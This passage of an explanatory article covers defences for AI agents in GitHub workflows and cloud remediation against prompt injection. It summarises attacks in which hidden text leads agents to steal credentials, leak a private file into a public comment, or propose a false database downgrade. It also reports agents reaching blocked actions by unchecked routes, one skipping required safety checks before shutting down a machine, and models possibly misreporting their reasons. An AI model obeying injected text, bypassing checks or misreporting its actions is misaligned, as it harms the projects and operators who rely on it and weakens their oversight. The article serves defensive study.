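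Restricting the agent's tools blocked all four attempts to steal a credential, because each needed a shell command. It also made one ordinary task fail for the same reason. Isbarov and colleagues warn that blocking the tested commands doesn't rule out other routes to the credential. An agent that can't run commands may still be able to write a file that a later step runs. Tool restrictions also don't stop an attacker from persuading an AI reviewer to ignore a flaw.

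It also matters how long a credential lasts. Cline's attacker published the altered package with a token that still worked about two weeks after the probable cache poisoning. Cline has since replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a method called trusted publishing, which works in three steps:

1. The release workflow asks GitHub for a signed statement of its identity, including the repository and the workflow file.
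2. The workflow presents this statement to the package registry, which compares it with the publisher that the maintainers have registered.
3. If they match, the registry issues a credential that soon expires.

The maintainers therefore have no permanent publishing token to store, lose or forget to revoke. But the permission to request the signed statement becomes valuable to attackers. RyotaK's attack on the Claude Code Action exchanged such a statement for a token that could write to the repository. Only the release job should have this permission, and that job should never run an agent on strangers' text.

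Short-lived credentials also don't help if the attacker's code is running inside the release workflow, for example through cache poisoning, because it can publish while the credential is valid. To prevent cache poisoning, a release workflow should not restore a cache that less trusted workflows can write to. The simplest way to ensure this is to build releases without a cache, though this takes longer. After the attack, Cline stopped using the cache in workflows that handle credentials. It also began to verify that replaced credentials no longer work, which would have caught its mistake of February 9.

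### What happens to the output

Restricting an agent's tools isn't enough when a script acts on the model's answer. Wang and colleagues advise action developers to offer outputs of a fixed type, such as a choice from a list of valid labels, instead of free text. The script should reject any other answer.

Stopping the agent from merging code also limits the damage, although all nine attacks still reached their original goals. In four of them, the goal was a misleading review, which the agent could still write. GitHub's *Copilot code review* announces that Copilot can now approve pull requests, which makes the limit more important. If a project counts that approval towards its merge requirements, an attacker who deceives Copilot can gain a required approval as well as a misleading comment.

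### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing

GitHub combined many of these measures in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available on October 28, 2026 (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026). GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary Actions job shares the same machine and can often read the same secrets. This is convenient for scripts whose behaviour the maintainers know in advance, but dangerous for an agent that a stranger may be steering. GitHub therefore designed the system assuming that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

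GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a run in roughly five stages:

1. A first job checks the role of whoever triggered the workflow. A second job cleans up the outside text. It turns HTML tags into plain text, for example, and removes links to sites that the maintainers haven't approved.
2. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall lets it reach only listed websites. Separate containers hold the model's API key and the credentials for other tools, and make the authenticated requests on the agent's behalf.
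3. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it can only record a request. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
4. Ordinary software checks the requests against the maintainers' rules, such as a limit of three pull requests per run, and removes secrets. A second AI model, with no permission to write, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code.
5. If the requests pass, separate jobs carry them out. Each has only the permissions that its kind of change requires.

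This design should stop most of the credential thefts described earlier. Guan and RyotaK told an agent to look for secrets in its environment, but this design keeps those secrets in another container. A hijacked agent also can't push code directly.

GitHub compromised on isolation, however, because a coding agent needs compilers and other programs from the runner, and reinstalling them in the container would be slow. The agent therefore has read-only access to the runner's files, with selected folders hidden, so its isolation depends on GitHub hiding the right ones. GitHub also warns that the container holding the model's key doesn't check which program is calling it. Hostile code running alongside the agent couldn't copy the key but could presumably use the model at the project's expense, up to the spending limit.

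The second AI model is a weaker barrier than the ordinary software. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent and receives the original prompt along with the proposed changes. A stranger's text could therefore reach both models, and text that deceived the agent is more likely to deceive a similar model than an unrelated one.

GitHub also filters what the agent can fetch according to who wrote it. In public repositories, the agent can fetch only material from owners, members and collaborators by default, though a trusted reviewer can approve other items with a label. Like other author filters, this makes it harder to run a bot that sorts strangers' bug reports. The bot has to read the reports, so its maintainers must either lower the threshold or have somebody label each one first.

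The protections apply only to writes that go through this checked route. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they do not cover write permissions a maintainer grants directly or custom jobs a maintainer adds. GitHub tells users to review custom steps and integrations separately. The default strict mode rejects direct write permissions, but some projects have them. Khelifi and colleagues reproduce a workflow from the kubestellar/console repository that limits the agent to three labels through the checked route but also gives the workflow direct permission to write to issues.

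Maintainers may also depend on settings they didn't write. Of the 365 projects in that study's sample, 108 took the source file for at least one workflow from another repository. These files contain permissions as well as prose instructions, so a maintainer who adopts one should read both.

### What GitLost got past

In GitLost, the agent read a private file it was allowed to read, then requested a type of comment it was allowed to post. Levi didn't need to steal a credential or escape from the container. The file was an ordinary README, so a search for passwords and keys would have found nothing.

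Separating the agent from the write step limits the kinds of change an agent can make, but doesn't ensure that a permitted comment is fit to publish. Maintainers also have to ensure that no run both handles private data and produces public output.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration, while Levi and colleagues at Noma say the flaw can't be fixed in code. Noma is right that code can't fix the model's tendency to follow a stranger's request, but too pessimistic about the leak. Ordinary software can record that a run has read a private repository and then refuse to post its output in a public one, without judging the text. GitHub said in March that it planned controls based on whether a repository is public or private. The October release included "enclaves", which Rojas says are designed to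 prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Nobody appears to have published a test of GitLost against them.

### GitHub's changes to Actions

Most pipeline agents still run as steps in ordinary workflows, so they depend on the security of GitHub Actions. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) published a plan to improve that security by locking the versions of the actions a workflow uses, setting safer defaults with more narrowly scoped credentials, and adding monitoring and network limits for runners.

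GitHub has made dependency lockfiles generally available, including on its free plan. A lockfile records exactly which version of each action a workflow should run. This addresses the attack on Trivy's users, because moving a version tag has no effect until somebody updates the lockfile. It doesn't help a project that records a version after the attacker has altered it, and it doesn't address prompt injection.

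The other changes were due later. Scoped secrets were due for general release about six months from March, according to Canadian Web Hosting's summary of the schedule. A preview of the firewall was due in six to nine months, between late September and late December 2026, with no date for its general release. Maintainers should check whether their plan includes either feature before relying on it. Even with the firewall, a hijacked agent could still put a secret in a public comment.

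In June, GitHub also removed the need for a personal access token, a risky credential, from its agentic workflows (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). Trivy's attacker used a stolen token of this kind to take over the repository.

### The disagreement over human approval

GitHub can require a maintainer to approve a run from an outside contributor before any job starts. Wang and colleagues count this requirement as an effective guard. Isbarov and colleagues do not score it alongside the other defences, because refusing approval also stops the service, and granting it leaves the agent as exposed as before.

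Wang and colleagues ask whether a stranger acting alone can reach the agent, which an approval gate prevents. Isbarov and colleagues ask whether an automatic service can be made safe, but adding an approval gate means the service is no longer fully automatic. For a maintainer, the gate's value depends on whether the approver can recognise an attack and how long that takes.

A hypothetical project receives 20 pull requests a day from outsiders and one attack a year, so its maintainers must review about 7,300 requests to catch that attack. At two minutes each, this takes roughly 240 hours a year. At ten seconds each, it takes about 20 hours, but ten seconds isn't long enough to read a changed configuration file or look for hidden text. People who have approved thousands of harmless requests may well stop reading them. Isbarov and colleagues didn't measure how often maintainers would approve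 a hostile run, so how much this happens in pipelines is uncertain.

The timing of an approval also affects what it can catch. Before the run, the reviewer sees the stranger's contribution but not what the agent will do with it. The person who assigned Guan's issue to Copilot had in effect approved the run, and couldn't see the hidden instructions. After the run, the reviewer sees the agent's proposed changes. Agentic Workflows lets maintainers require this second kind of approval before any write job starts, according to Rojas. A reviewer at this stage could have recognised the private file in GitLost's comment, but would be much less likely to catch a distorted review, where the only sign of the attack is a missing warning.

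Maintainers can require manual approval only for unusually risky runs, such as when a pull request changes the agent's own instructions or an agent that has read private material tries to post a public comment. Ordinary software can detect both conditions, so maintainers would see few enough requests to read each one properly. An approval should apply only to the exact version that the maintainer read. Otherwise, an attacker can submit something harmless, wait for approval and then change it.

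## Defences for cloud remediation agents

A remediation agent is easier to protect than an assistant that summarises web pages, which cannot do its job if strangers' text is removed. The agent reads telemetry in formats that the operator can list in advance, and it seldom needs the exact words a visitor typed. Most repairs also come from a short list, such as restarting a service, adding capacity or returning to an earlier release. The operator can therefore limit both the text that reaches the model and the actions that the model can cause.

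### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, which takes outsiders' text out of telemetry before the agent reads it. The operator sets it up before deploying the agent:

1. The crawler and fuzzer from AIOpsDoom explore the application and send faulty requests, with a harmless marker in place of the attacker's text.
2. AIOpsShield searches all the resulting logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including re-encoded copies. Any field that contains it is one that outsiders can write to.
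3. For each affected type of log entry, a language model writes a pattern that separates the outsider's part from the rest. Software tests the pattern and asks for another if it fails. For strictly structured records, ordinary code derives the pattern.

When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each entry with these patterns and replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused forty errors. Engineers keep the original log.

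The setup produced 84 patterns for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the astronomy shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their main attacks, which had succeeded 90% of the time, and none worked.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the same tool found the fields and attacked them, so the test was very unlikely to reveal a field that the tool doesn't reach. An attacker who finds such a field would get past AIOpsShield, which changes only entries that match a pattern. The researchers reply that defenders can read their own source code and add whatever the tool missed. That is an advantage, but a new release may add log messages, and the operator would then need to repeat the setup.

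To measure the effect on ordinary work, the researchers gave an agent 12 tasks three times each, without any attack. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. But the tasks covered only two faults, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither depended on anything a visitor typed. If a login page crashed only for names containing an apostrophe, the label would hide those names from the agent, removing the best clue to the cause.

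Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that AIOpsShield may fail on telemetry with no regular structure, and they recommend that people check the patterns. The defence also doesn't stop an attacker who poisons another source the agent reads or gives the agent a malicious tool.

### Filters that leave the text in place

The three detectors that missed all or most of AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses checked each line of telemetry and system output separately, and never flagged a clean line. A detector has to recognise hostile text by its content, whereas AIOpsShield removes text based on its source, so it can remove a believable false diagnosis as easily as a crude command.

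The security-log study by Pandey and Bhujang compared an undefended model with three defences that also leave the attacker's text in the model's input. The table gives the average success of their four attack methods, then the success of the best method for each task.

| Defence | Average | Classify | Summarise | Recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Label each field as untrusted data | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
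| Labels and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and a fixed set of answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The average falls with each row, but the best attack on classification worked about twice as often with fixed answers as with labels alone. Fixed answers restrict what the model can write, but by then it has already read the false claim and perhaps believed it.

Removing the text of requests would be a poor solution for a security assistant, because an intruder's request often contains the evidence of the intrusion. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the specific fields that support its verdict whenever it judges activity to be harmless.

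### Letting the model choose a repair but not write the command

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits the actions a model can take in response to security incidents. The model names the target and chooses from six intents: block a network address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a prepared template.

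Trusted software checks that the intent is on the list and that the target has the right form, such as a valid address. It then builds the command from a template and checks the result for forbidden programs and special characters. A misled model can still choose the wrong action or target, but it can't invent a command.

The system also uses NeMo Guardrails, a package that makes separate model calls to look for injected instructions in each request and sensitive data in each answer. On 200 hostile records, it raised the detection rate from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary log lines. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Using a small model to screen requests first cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

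The 94.5% figure is weak evidence about false diagnoses. The researchers made the hostile records by taking requests for harmful content from public collections and wrapping them in log formats. Those requests look quite different from a plausible explanation of a server fault.

Koutidis and colleagues also ran three simulated intrusions, which produced 54 alerts and 41 proposed actions:

- For password guessing, the model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times.
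- For a hostile program, it proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field. The researchers say the form check would have rejected this.
- For misuse of a valid account, it proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

The system held all 41 actions for approval and executed none. The researchers count the four wrong choices as contained because blocking an address is on the list of allowed actions, but an allowed action can still do harm. For example, a correctly formatted address might belong to a payment provider, and a format check wouldn't detect this.

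The six intents also leave out software updates and configuration rollbacks, which a cloud remediation agent would often need. Koutidis and colleagues say these would require either a longer list of intents or human approval.

### Permissions, admission checks and reversible changes

Cloud permissions still apply when the model and the software around it both fail. AWS advises customers to give its agent read-only access and, where possible, to limit it to particular resources. For agents that make changes, Microsoft recommends starting with write access to a single resource. Microsoft's list of commands for its own agent includes one that assigns roles. Operators should withhold the permission that command needs, since a misled agent could use it to widen access.

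A permission that the cloud platform enforces is also more dependable than a rule about one of the agent's tools. Microsoft's engineers found that when an action was blocked in one tool, their agent could still perform it through another route that skipped the check. They closed that gap, but say they still discover others. They also run the agent's tools, and any code it writes, in an isolated virtual machine that never holds real credentials. A proxy outside the machine adds a short-lived credential to each approved request, valid for only one operation at one destination. This makes credentials harder to steal, but it doesn't stop the agent from making harmful changes that its permissions allow.

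Kubernetes admission checks can stop some of those changes. They examine each request to start a workload and can refuse it before anything runs. A rule might reject containers configured to control the host machine, or programs from a source that the company hasn't approved. The check evaluates only the workload, so a convincing diagnosis can't change the result. Straiker's demonstration cluster had no such checks.

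Operators will need exceptions because some legitimate monitoring software needs access to the host. Each exception should name the exact program. Otherwise, an attacker can disguise a hostile workload as a monitoring tool.

Bilal and colleagues argue that an agent with more power to make changes needs stronger checks that it can't bypass. The checks they describe include staged rollout, in which the system applies a change to a small part of the service, monitors the result, and reverses the change if something goes wrong.

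However, reversal can be incomplete. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that deleting steps from an agent's conversation doesn't undo a file change or recall a request the agent has already sent. The paper cites an audit of 63 cases in which the model's server kept data from an abandoned line of work. In 25 of them, that data changed a later decision.

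They also recommend keeping a detailed record of each run, including the source and trust level of everything the agent read and the authority and approval behind each action. Ordinary code should write this record to a store that the agent can't change, because the model may misreport why it acted. Access to the record should be restricted because it may contain secrets, as Cursor's session traces did.

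### One false log entry, layer by layer

Suppose a visitor to an online shop requests a product that doesn't exist and puts a false diagnosis in the request. It blames the error on the current database release and recommends an older one, which has a publicly known vulnerability. Pasquini and colleagues use a similar downgrade to illustrate their attack. Each defence could stop it, but each could also fail:

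| Defence | How it could stop the downgrade | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsShield | Replaces the diagnosis with a label | The setup missed that field |
| Fixed list of repairs | Allows only releases on an approved list | It checks only that the version number has the right form |
| Narrow permissions | The agent can't change the database | The agent's job includes database repairs |
| Admission check | Refuses a release with a known vulnerability | The agent installs the release by a route the check doesn't cover |
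| Human approval | An engineer asks where the diagnosis came from | The engineer accepts it |
| Staged rollout | Reverses the change if errors rise | The old release runs normally |

Staged rollout is the weakest defence here. It catches repairs that visibly break something, but a database downgraded to a vulnerable version can still answer every query correctly. If the attacker stops sending bad requests after the downgrade, the error count will fall and the repair will seem to have worked. Reversing the downgrade later won't recover data the attacker has already stolen.

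The approved list and the admission check are more reliable because neither depends on the diagnosis, but they can also block a genuine repair. If a security update breaks the shop, the quickest fix may be to roll back to the vulnerable release for an hour. A person should make that decision, and may want to restrict access to the database while that release is running.

The record doesn't prevent the downgrade, but it lets investigators trace the repair back to a visitor's request and look for other repairs based on the same text.

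### What approval can catch and what it costs

In Microsoft's example of the 3:47 a.m. memory alert, the agent chose all the evidence that the engineer saw before approving the restart. In the downgrade case, the agent could truthfully report the number of errors and the installed release, and its only false statement would be that the release caused the errors. Returning to an earlier release is also a common repair, so the proposal wouldn't look strange.

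The approval message could instead show the original log entry and mark the parts that outsiders can write, which AIOpsShield's setup already identifies. An engineer would then have a good chance of noticing repair advice where a web address belongs, though Pasquini and colleagues didn't test this.

Waiting for approval prolongs an outage. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, approval adds ten minutes to each, and a minute of outage costs $200. Approval then costs

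100 × 10 × $200 = $200,000 a year.

Suppose also that a hostile repair would cost $5 million (all the numbers in this example are invented). If engineers reject half of the hostile repairs they see, approval pays for itself when they see at least one every 12.5 years. If they reject only one in ten, they must see at least one every 2.5 years for approval to pay for itself. The value of approval therefore depends heavily on how well the message helps engineers recognise a false diagnosis.

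A company could let the agent restart a service automatically but require approval to change a software version, a network rule or a permission. Microsoft's engineers are developing a check that considers the target and the evidence as well as the type of repair. In one incident, which involved no attacker, their agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because a similar case had turned out well. A program that counted the completed checks would have prevented the shutdown.

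Microsoft advises customers to begin in Review mode, watch the agent for two to four weeks, and then automate the repairs they consistently approve. This is a sensible test of whether the agent handles ordinary faults well, but it doesn't test resistance to attack. An attacker could imitate the kind of incident that the customer has automated.

### What the vendors' defaults allow

The table lists the documented settings for Microsoft's and AWS's agents as of early December 2026. The AWS column comes from AWS's release notes and the documentation Takayama quotes.

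| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Read-only | Read-only; changes are off |
| Approval of changes | Not required by default in new incident response plans and scheduled tasks | Required for every change |
| Who approves | An SRE Agent Administrator | An operator |
| Refused even with approval | Deletions, Key Vault commands, changes to resources with a read-only lock | Deletions, changes to permissions boundaries (upper limits on a role's power), operations that pass a role to another service |
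| Where actions are recorded | Application Insights | CloudTrail |

A new Azure agent can't change anything on its own. If a plan calls for a change the agent has no permission to make, the agent asks an administrator for temporary access for that one operation, and Microsoft says the agent doesn't keep that access. But if a customer grants the agent permanent write access and leaves a new plan on its default setting, the agent can make changes without asking. Microsoft's engineers describe a stricter arrangement in which every change waits for approval, so customers should check each plan's setting.

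AWS has kept its approval requirement while making its agent more capable. According to the *Document history*, AWS added instructions on December 2 for running a repair plan one stage at a time and rolling back the plan's changes.

Azure customers can also write rules that allow a tool, deny it, or make the agent ask first. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* explains that Autonomous mode approves "ask" requests automatically, so an "ask" rule provides no protection in that mode. Even in Review mode, any user can add an "allow" rule to their own conversation, and the tool then runs without approval. Users can't override a "deny" rule this way, although an administrator's custom script can. A customer who wants to prevent database downgrades should therefore use a "deny" rule, and also withhold the cloud permission in case the agent finds a route that the rule doesn't cover.
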